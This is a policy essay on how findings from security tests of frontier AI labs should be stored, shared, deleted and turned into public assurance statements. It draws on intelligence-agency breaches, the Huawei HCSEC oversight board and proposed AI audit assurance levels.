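The best reply is that intelligence agencies already hold secrets at least as dangerous and that most labs have weaker defences than the NSA. Thiergart's 2025 estimate put most labs no higher than SL3. This would be a good argument for keeping the only copy of the report at the NSA, but the lab needs its own copy to fix the vulnerabilities. The agency's copy can therefore only add to the risk while the lab is fixing them, which is when the report is most useful to a thief.

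Intruders have also breached government systems that hold other people's sensitive information. One was the Homeland Security Information Network, which the department shares with its partners. Senator Warner's office described the exposed information as unclassified but highly sensitive, and Warner called for all the partners to receive timely information and help reducing their risks. A shared store of lab findings would likewise make each lab depend on an owner it could not inspect or replace.

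Private specialists would face the same difficulty. Irregular works for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if it kept their full reports, one intrusion or one corrupt manager could expose both labs. This risk is a reason to restrict what every assessor keeps, including those that have never reported a breach, but not to stop testing, because a lab's vulnerabilities exist whether or not anyone records them.

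### Keeping the findings at the lab

A lab can reduce the danger before the test begins by requiring the testers to store their notes on its premises. They would work on lab-supplied computers, on a network separate from the one they are attacking, and leave without copies. An intruder would then have to break into the lab itself to get the report. The lab should keep the notes from most of its own staff too, since an insider could use them as easily as a foreign intelligence service could.

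The drawback for oversight is that the lab controls the evidence against it. The lab could delete an embarrassing page before a regulator arrived. The testers can guard against this by giving the regulator a digital fingerprint of the final report, like those used to check firmware. The regulator can't read the report from the fingerprint, but can visit the lab and check that the report still matches. If the lab has destroyed the report, the regulator will at least know that the lab broke the rules.

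Government testers may have another problem with this arrangement, because they can leave classified notes only with cleared people in approved rooms. A lab without such a room would have to build one, or the agency would have to write a version of the report that omits its methods. Either way, the engineers making the repairs could get less information than they need.

### Avoiding a central store

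Some details may still have to leave the building, for instance if an agency wants specialists at its headquarters to study an unusual weakness. The assessor should then keep each lab's material in a separate compartment with its own keys and a small list of readers. After Vault 7, the CIA task force recommended similar separation for the agency's zero-days and hacking tools. The Gold folder apparently wasn't stolen, which is some evidence that separation helps. No employee should be able to open more than one lab's compartment, and a manager like Williams should not get access to any automatically.

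This makes it harder to see patterns across the industry. If three labs use the same badly designed login system, three separate teams may each report it as one company's mistake. A regulator would also struggle to compare labs or notice that one of them repeats a failure every year.

The teams could share a short description of the type of weakness, without the lab's name or the steps of the attack. They could also report a flaw in a common product directly to its maker. But removing names would protect a frontier lab less than it protects a bank, because there are so few labs that a well-informed reader might guess which one had the problem.

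### Deleting findings after repair

The assessor should set a deletion date before it takes any information away. If it tested five labs every quarter, as it would under Nevo's proposal, it would produce 20 reports a year and hold 200 after ten years without deletions. Deleting each report after 90 days would leave it with about five at any time.

Fixing every hole would make old reports less dangerous, but they would still describe how the labs' networks fit together and which mistakes the staff tend to make. Copies can also survive in backups, emails and personal notebooks, so a promise to delete the reports means little unless the assessor knows where its copies are. An outside inspector could check this cheaply by searching for a harmless test document after its deletion date.

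Deletion removes evidence that investigators or later testers may need. If a state steals a model two years after a test, investigators would want to know whether the lab had been warned about the route the thieves used. Next year's testers would also want to check old repairs. The lab could keep one encrypted copy for several years and split the key with a regulator, so that neither could read it alone. This would preserve the evidence, but some of the danger would remain.

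### Repairing before reporting

Details should stay with the lab and the testers until the lab has closed the most serious holes and the testers have confirmed the repairs. The delay matters because a theft can go unnoticed for a year, as Vault 7 did. If a spy copied a lab's report the day the testers finished it, and the lab fixed everything within 30 days, the specific routes in the report would be useless for the other 11 months.

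Officials and other outsiders would learn about a serious weakness later than they might want to. They might also form too favourable a view of the lab, since the report would list a fix for every problem. Worse, a lab could postpone the report indefinitely by never finishing the repairs.

A deadline would prevent that. In their example of a compulsory regime, Mitch and colleagues suggested 30 days for critical failures. If the lab missed the deadline, the assessor could tell the regulator that a critical problem remained and how long the lab had known about it, without revealing the attack route. Some repairs, such as redesigning a network, will take longer. In those cases the lab could remove the weights from the vulnerable machines or restrict access to them until the repair was finished.

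### Telling labs about a compromise

An assessor that suspects a breach should have to tell every lab whose information may have been exposed, even if it can't yet prove that anyone took it. The contract could require this notice within 24 hours. Each lab could then change passwords, search its logs for signs that someone used the attack routes described in the assessor's report, and finish any outstanding repairs sooner.

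The NSA's silence about its missing tools is the best argument for a fixed rule. The agency reportedly waited because its sensors had not detected anyone using them, but a thief can keep a tool, or a lab's report, until it is most useful. FireEye's quick release of countermeasures is a better model. An assessor could prepare countermeasures for each lab during the test, so the lab would know which accounts to close first after a breach.

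The duty would be worthless unless the assessor monitored its own systems well enough to notice a theft. The assessor would also have to presume the worst when its records were incomplete. An agency in the CIA's position, unable to tell whether it had lost 180 gigabytes or 34 terabytes, should assume that the thief has everything it held.

An intelligence agency would probably ask for an exception to watch an intruder secretly before closing the breach. Secrecy can be justified, since a warning to five companies might also reach the intruder. But if the agency could grant itself the exception, it could repeat the decision it made about the Shadow Brokers' tools. A judge or an independent official with clearance could instead approve a short delay after weighing the value of watching the intruder against the risk to the labs.

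Prompt warnings can also disrupt oversight. A lab that received one would have good reason to suspend tests and refuse to share information until the assessor had repaired its own network. A lab that disliked being tested might prolong the suspension, so the rules should let a second assessor take over within a fixed time.

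## Turning classified findings into assurance the public can use

Strictly limiting access to findings about a lab's weaknesses keeps them from attackers, but also from the customers, investors and legislators who must decide whether to trust the lab. An assessor can tell these people something useful without helping an attacker, but a statement that the lab passed doesn't show whether the assessor was demanding or lenient.

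### From a finding to a public statement

Suppose testers find an old backup server that holds a copy of a lab's weights, and an ordinary employee's account can open it. They reached the server with a technique an intelligence agency showed them. The table shows how this hypothetical finding reaches the public.

| Step | Who needs to know | What to keep from everyone else, and why |
|---|---|---|
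| Discovery | The testers and the lab's control group | The server, the account and the order of the steps, which would let a thief repeat the attack |
| Explanation | A few lab engineers with security clearances | The agency's technique, because its foreign targets could learn to block it |
| Repair | The engineers who run the server, and the supplier if its product is at fault | The layout of the training cluster, a trade secret that a supplier might pass to a rival lab |
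| Retest | The testers, and a regulator if there is one | Any new weakness that the repair has created |
| Public statement | Everyone | Whatever is still sensitive from the earlier steps |

An assessor that records why it withheld each passage can release more later, because the reasons expire at different times. Attack details lose most of their value to a thief once testers confirm that the weakness is fixed. A trade secret stays valuable until rivals catch up, and an agency may want to protect a technique for decades. If the assessor marks the whole report secret, a password that the lab changed years ago stays hidden for as long as the agency's technique does.

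The lab knows its own trade secrets and the agency knows its own methods, so each should be able to ask for cuts, but neither should be able to change the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside checks on labs in which a company would get a structured chance to correct factual errors, with safeguards to keep it from influencing the conclusions.

### What outsiders learn from each kind of publication

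A reader who sees only a dated pass or fail can tell whether the lab satisfied its testers that day, but not whether the testers imitated a lone amateur or a state.

A statement of the level reached, with the test's scope and exclusions, is much more useful. An assessor might write that a lab withstood a 12-week OC3-class attack on the network that holds its weights, and that nobody tested its staff, hardware or cloud provider. A customer worried about bribery would then know that the test did not cover the lab's staff.

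Such a statement can still mislead if the lab picks a flattering scope. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that protects its public service well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring, but leaves its training systems and stored weights less protected. A favourable report on the public service would be accurate, but a reader might think it applied to the whole company.

Assessors can also publish findings from several firms without naming the firms, as British regulators do after CBEST tests. Their thematic summaries describe shared weaknesses, such as weak passwords and badly configured systems. A bank's security team can check its own systems for the same faults, but the summaries help an industry improve more than they help anyone choose a company, because depositors can't find out which banks had the faults.

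There are so few frontier labs that readers could often guess which one a summary described. The assessor could combine several years of findings or include cloud providers and chip companies, but the lessons would arrive later or be less specific.

Another option is to release a public edition of a restricted report. For fiscal year 2021, DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, prepared a public edition of its annual report and a fuller one that it shared only with Congress and officials. Outsiders can learn from the public reports which weapons the office tested and whether it thought the testing was adequate. They have to trust members of Congress, who can compare the two editions, to object if a cut seems meant to avoid embarrassment rather than protect security.

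Finally, a board whose members have security clearances can read all the evidence and publish its own judgement. The value of that judgement depends on the board's staff, its powers and its freedom to complain. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the British intelligence agencies for Parliament, has used that freedom. In its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), it welcomed first steps towards fixing the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own governance, resources and remit. Readers of the committee's reports from that period, including one on China, therefore know to allow for what it may have missed.

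### Britain's Huawei centre

The same committee helped create the best public example of a cleared board reporting on a company's secrets. British phone and internet networks used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and the government wanted to know whether the equipment was safe. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for flaws in Huawei's products and source code. Its analysts did not attack Huawei's own network, so the centre is a precedent for publishing a verdict but not for running a red team.

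Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff of about 40. In June 2013 the committee questioned this arrangement and recommended that the analysts work for GCHQ, or at least that the government oversee the centre more closely. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, rejected the change of employer. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, and Darroch thought outsiders would have trouble getting complete access to its code and engineers. He accepted that the arrangement looked like a conflict of interest, so he recommended that GCHQ lead the hiring of senior staff and that a new board oversee the centre.

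The analysts also needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold. In 2017 three recruits failed it and had to leave.

The board began work in 2014. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) lists 11 members:

- five officials, including the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who chaired it
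- three Huawei executives, one of them the deputy chair
- the centre's own managing director
- one security executive each from BT and Vodafone

GCHQ had the final say if the members disagreed. The government paid Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence every year. For 2020 the auditors found that Huawei had filled six of nine hardware requests late. Huawei had also been slow to renew the letter that gave the centre's director control over money and hiring. The board concluded that neither lapse had harmed the centre's independence. The auditors did not assess the security of the centre's building and computers, or the quality of the testing, which the NCSC reviewed separately.

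Huawei's ownership of the centre caused another problem that the auditors could not fix. The trade sanctions that the United States imposed on Huawei in 2019 also applied to the centre and delayed some of its testing tools. The centre had to move to a new company in November 2020 to escape the sanctions.

The centre normally sent each finding to three recipients at once. The NCSC assessed the national risk, the affected network operators protected their systems, and Huawei prepared a fix. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw, and did so in 2019. That gave British operators time to protect themselves, but Huawei's customers in other countries had to wait for a fix.

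### What "limited assurance" told the public

In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, which covered 2014–15, the HCSEC Oversight Board judged that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". But in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, the board could offer "only limited assurance" of this.

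Huawei had originally given the analysts only part of its source code, and engineers could not reliably build the same program twice from the same code. So an analyst could approve the code without being able to show that British networks were running it. Huawei sent the code again, and in a trial with four products its engineers made the build process repeatable for one. An assessor of an AI lab needs similar proof that the network it tested is the one that holds the model weights.

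The HCSEC Oversight Board again gave limited assurance in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* and in its 2020 report. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), thought that technology companies could learn from the findings where to focus their own security work. The 2020 report is specific enough for that, though an attacker would still need to find the individual flaws. It describes default passwords and other basic mistakes, and an outdated operating system that engineers had updated or replaced on only 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards.

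It also shows why fixes need retesting. Huawei repaired several critical flaws in its fixed-line network equipment but introduced another major problem in the process. The NCSC then required Huawei to rewrite the code, and the centre examined the new version in 2020.

Huawei's representatives on the board agreed to these reports, and the members decided each time that the report needed no confidential annex, so the public got the full analysis. The need for agreement may have softened the wording, but the verdict was still unfavourable. The board also published points in Huawei's favour, including the NCSC's view that Chinese state interference had not caused the defects.

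In July 2020 the government committed to removing Huawei's equipment from British 5G networks by 2027, as reported in Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*. The immediate cause was a tightening of American sanctions in May, rather than the board's verdict. The sanctions forced Huawei to change its components, and the NCSC doubted that it and the centre could still provide enough assurance about some of the new products.

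The 2021 report also warned that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's choice of which products the centre examined, although the NCSC was supposed to choose freely. After that, the public reports stopped. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* attributes the decision to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* says it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports. Both outlets relied on the *Telegraph*, so they amount to one source. The board's rules had always let the National Security Adviser decide who received its reports, so a minister could end publication without breaking them.

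### How much a pass is worth

The Huawei board explained its verdicts, but an assessor of AI labs might publish only the names of those that passed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 labs are secure against a certain attacker and that all 200 pass a test. Some of the 800 insecure labs pass too, because the testers miss their weaknesses. If s is the share of labs that are secure and q is the share of insecure labs that pass, then:

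P(secure given a pass) = s / (s + (1 − s)q)

| Insecure labs that pass | All labs that pass | Chance that a lab with a pass is secure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 20% |
| 80% | 840 | 24% |
| 50% | 600 | 33% |
| 10% | 280 | 71% |
| 2% | 216 | 93% |

Before the test, a reader would give any lab a 20 per cent chance of being secure. A pass on the easy test in the second row raises that to only 24 per cent, while a pass on the hard test in the fourth row raises it to 71 per cent, even though the public announcement could be identical.

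Readers could tell from the failure rate which test they were looking at, since 16 per cent of labs fail in the second row and 72 per cent in the fourth. The formula's denominator is the share of all labs that pass, so a reader can divide 20 per cent by the pass rate to get the answer. If no lab fails, a reader learns nothing from a pass.

Labs could invalidate this calculation by retaking the test. An insecure lab with a 10 per cent chance of passing each time has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. If labs can make five attempts and announce only their best result, the probability that a lab that passes is secure falls from 71 to 38 per cent. An assessor therefore has to publish the number of attempts as well.

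A failure rate would also be unreliable with only five labs, since a single result changes it by 20 percentage points. The assessor can supplement it with the same team's record against other companies, or with the share of planted weaknesses that the team found. The assessor can also describe the test's difficulty by giving the team's size, time, starting access and permitted methods. Without either a failure rate or a description of the difficulty, readers can't distinguish a 24 per cent pass from a 71 per cent one.

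A reader who believes that no lab can yet withstand OC5 would set s to zero and treat any pass at that level as evidence that the test was weak.

### The 2026 dispute over secret tests

The American government has chosen to publish neither for the test of models' hacking skill that Executive Order 14409 created. In August 2026 Semafor reported that the White House had discussed its framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to release the details. The arguments about this secrecy also apply to tests of labs' defences.

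Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives Congress's auditors no role. The public also cannot get the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. Companies presumably learn their own scores, but she says many security professionals at firms that run critical infrastructure will not see them. Companies also had money at stake in the discussions. Tucker described technology giants pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts.

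Hickok accepts that secrecy stops foreign hackers from working out which exploits the government can detect. Semafor's columnist adds that the framework may give the government early knowledge of offensive and defensive techniques, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also thinks critics overestimate what officials are hiding. In his view, "there isn't a ball to hide yet" because the science of evaluating AI is as immature as aviation was in the 1920s.

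The argument about exploits is persuasive only for the test's contents. An examination board keeps its questions secret but still publishes the syllabus and the failure rate. The government could likewise publish how many models it tested, how many crossed the threshold and who checked the method, without revealing any exploits.

The comparison with aviation favours publication. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the American government to publish the causes of civil air accidents, which let builders and pilots learn from other people's crashes. If the government's tests are still immature, readers also need to know that before they rely on the results.

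In her Federation of American Scientists proposal, Liu suggests that government-sponsored research centres act as outside assessors. She also suggests that NIST, the standards institute, publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to powerful models. She concedes that an outside assessor would add time and cost, but thinks this is manageable. One of the centres could read the classified test and tell the public whether it measures what the NSA claims. The exploits would stay secret, but the public would have to trust the centre instead of the NSA.

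### How much access each claim requires

An assessor that sees only what a lab chooses to show can't make a strong claim about that lab. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that link the strength of an assessor's claim to the access the assessor had. The levels apply to both safety and security audits.

| Level | Access | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can claim | What could still be wrong |
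|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of several versions of a model, selected documents, a few interviews | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Found no glaring problem in the system examined | Practice may differ from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Sample logs, internal security documents, interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | Checked directly that the lab did what it said, in the areas sampled | Problems elsewhere, or a skilled fraud |
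| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Probably would have found most concealment | Tampered hardware, or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and hardware samples to destroy | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The conclusion holds even if the lab tried to cheat | An entirely new method of deception |

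Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult then and AAL-4 infeasible. At AAL-3 someone other than the lab would have to pay the auditors, and AAL-4 would probably need government involvement and security clearances.

An assurance level indicates how far the auditor relied on the lab's word, but not which attackers the lab could keep out. An auditor could spend years inside a lab and establish, at AAL-3, that its defences meet SL2 and no more. A classified red team could attack with OC4 strength without reading the lab's logs. If it got in, that would be convincing evidence that the lab was vulnerable, but a failed attack wouldn't show that the lab was secure, because there might be a second, unprotected copy of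 the weights that nobody had mentioned.

The highest cost estimates are also below the $10 million budget that RAND assigns to one OC4 operation, before allowing for private testers' wages. A lab that bought the most thorough audit would still need to pay separately for a realistic simulation of a state attack. A public statement should give the assurance level and the class of attacker.

### What a public statement should contain

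A useful statement would include at least:

- the assessor, who paid it, who set the scope and who could ask for cuts
- the dates of the test, an expiry date, and the changes that would end the statement's validity sooner
- the class of attacker, the size of the team, the time it had and the access it started with
- which campaigns it tried (remote intrusion, recruitment, hardware) and what the rules excluded
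- the result for each goal, whether the lab's staff noticed, and the number of attempts
- how many serious problems remained after the repair deadline
- a failure rate or another measure of difficulty
- how far the assessor relied on the lab's word, using an assurance level or something similar
- the reason for each omission, and which cleared outsiders have read the full report

For example, an assessor might report that ten testers spent four months imitating an OC3 attacker. They started with an employee's account and tried three times to copy a marker file. They succeeded once, and nobody at the lab noticed for nine days. The lab closed the route within three weeks, and the attack failed when it was retried. The testers did not try to recruit insiders, attack hardware or go through the cloud provider. The same team had reached its goal at seven of nine similar companies. The statement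 would expire after six months, or sooner if the lab opened another data centre.

An attacker would learn from this that nobody had tested the staff. That is a real drawback, but a state that wanted the weights would probably try to recruit them anyway. Customers would learn much more, including that the lab had once failed to notice a theft for over a week.

A government could still abuse the system by declassifying only the results it likes. It might publish passes for labs that sell to the Pentagon and keep a rival's pass secret. The best protection is to fix the publication date before the test starts and require a notice if the statement doesn't appear. Outsiders expected a report from the Huawei board every year, so they could tell when the reports had stopped. Congress or Parliament should write these requirements into law, since officials can end a voluntary practice without explanation.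 The cleared outsiders also need a legal right to announce that a public edition is misleading, even if they can't say how.

Results can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may mislead within days or weeks, and they want a finding to lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold. A security statement should lapse when a lab adds a data centre or gives a partner its own copy of the weights, but not necessarily when it adds a new model, which may run on the same well-protected machines as its other models. The lab would have to report such changes, and an assessor with continuous monitoring could check that it had done so.

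If an assessor suddenly withdrew its statement, attackers could also infer that the lab had become vulnerable. Regular expiry dates would make the end of a statement less conspicuous. After a serious discovery, the assessor could also delay the withdrawal while the lab removed its weights from the affected machines. The delay should be short, because customers would be relying on a statement that the assessor knew was wrong.

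Labs will want to use good results as advertising. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* opens with the board's description of British oversight as "arguably the toughest and most rigorous in the world". The board was praising the people who checked Huawei, and its report gave only limited assurance about the company's equipment. Something similar happened in 2013, when Darroch called the evaluation centre a model for cooperation between government and business, but SecurityWeek's account of Huawei's reaction presented the company itself as the model.

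A testing contract can require a lab to quote the result with its exclusions, expiry date and failure rate. It can also let the assessor publicly correct misleading advertisements. The assessor should avoid labels that a lab could present as a grade. The Huawei board used "limited assurance" as a warning, but in the proposed assurance levels it is the name of the lowest acceptable audit. A lab could truthfully use the phrase in a press release, and many readers would not know which meaning applied.
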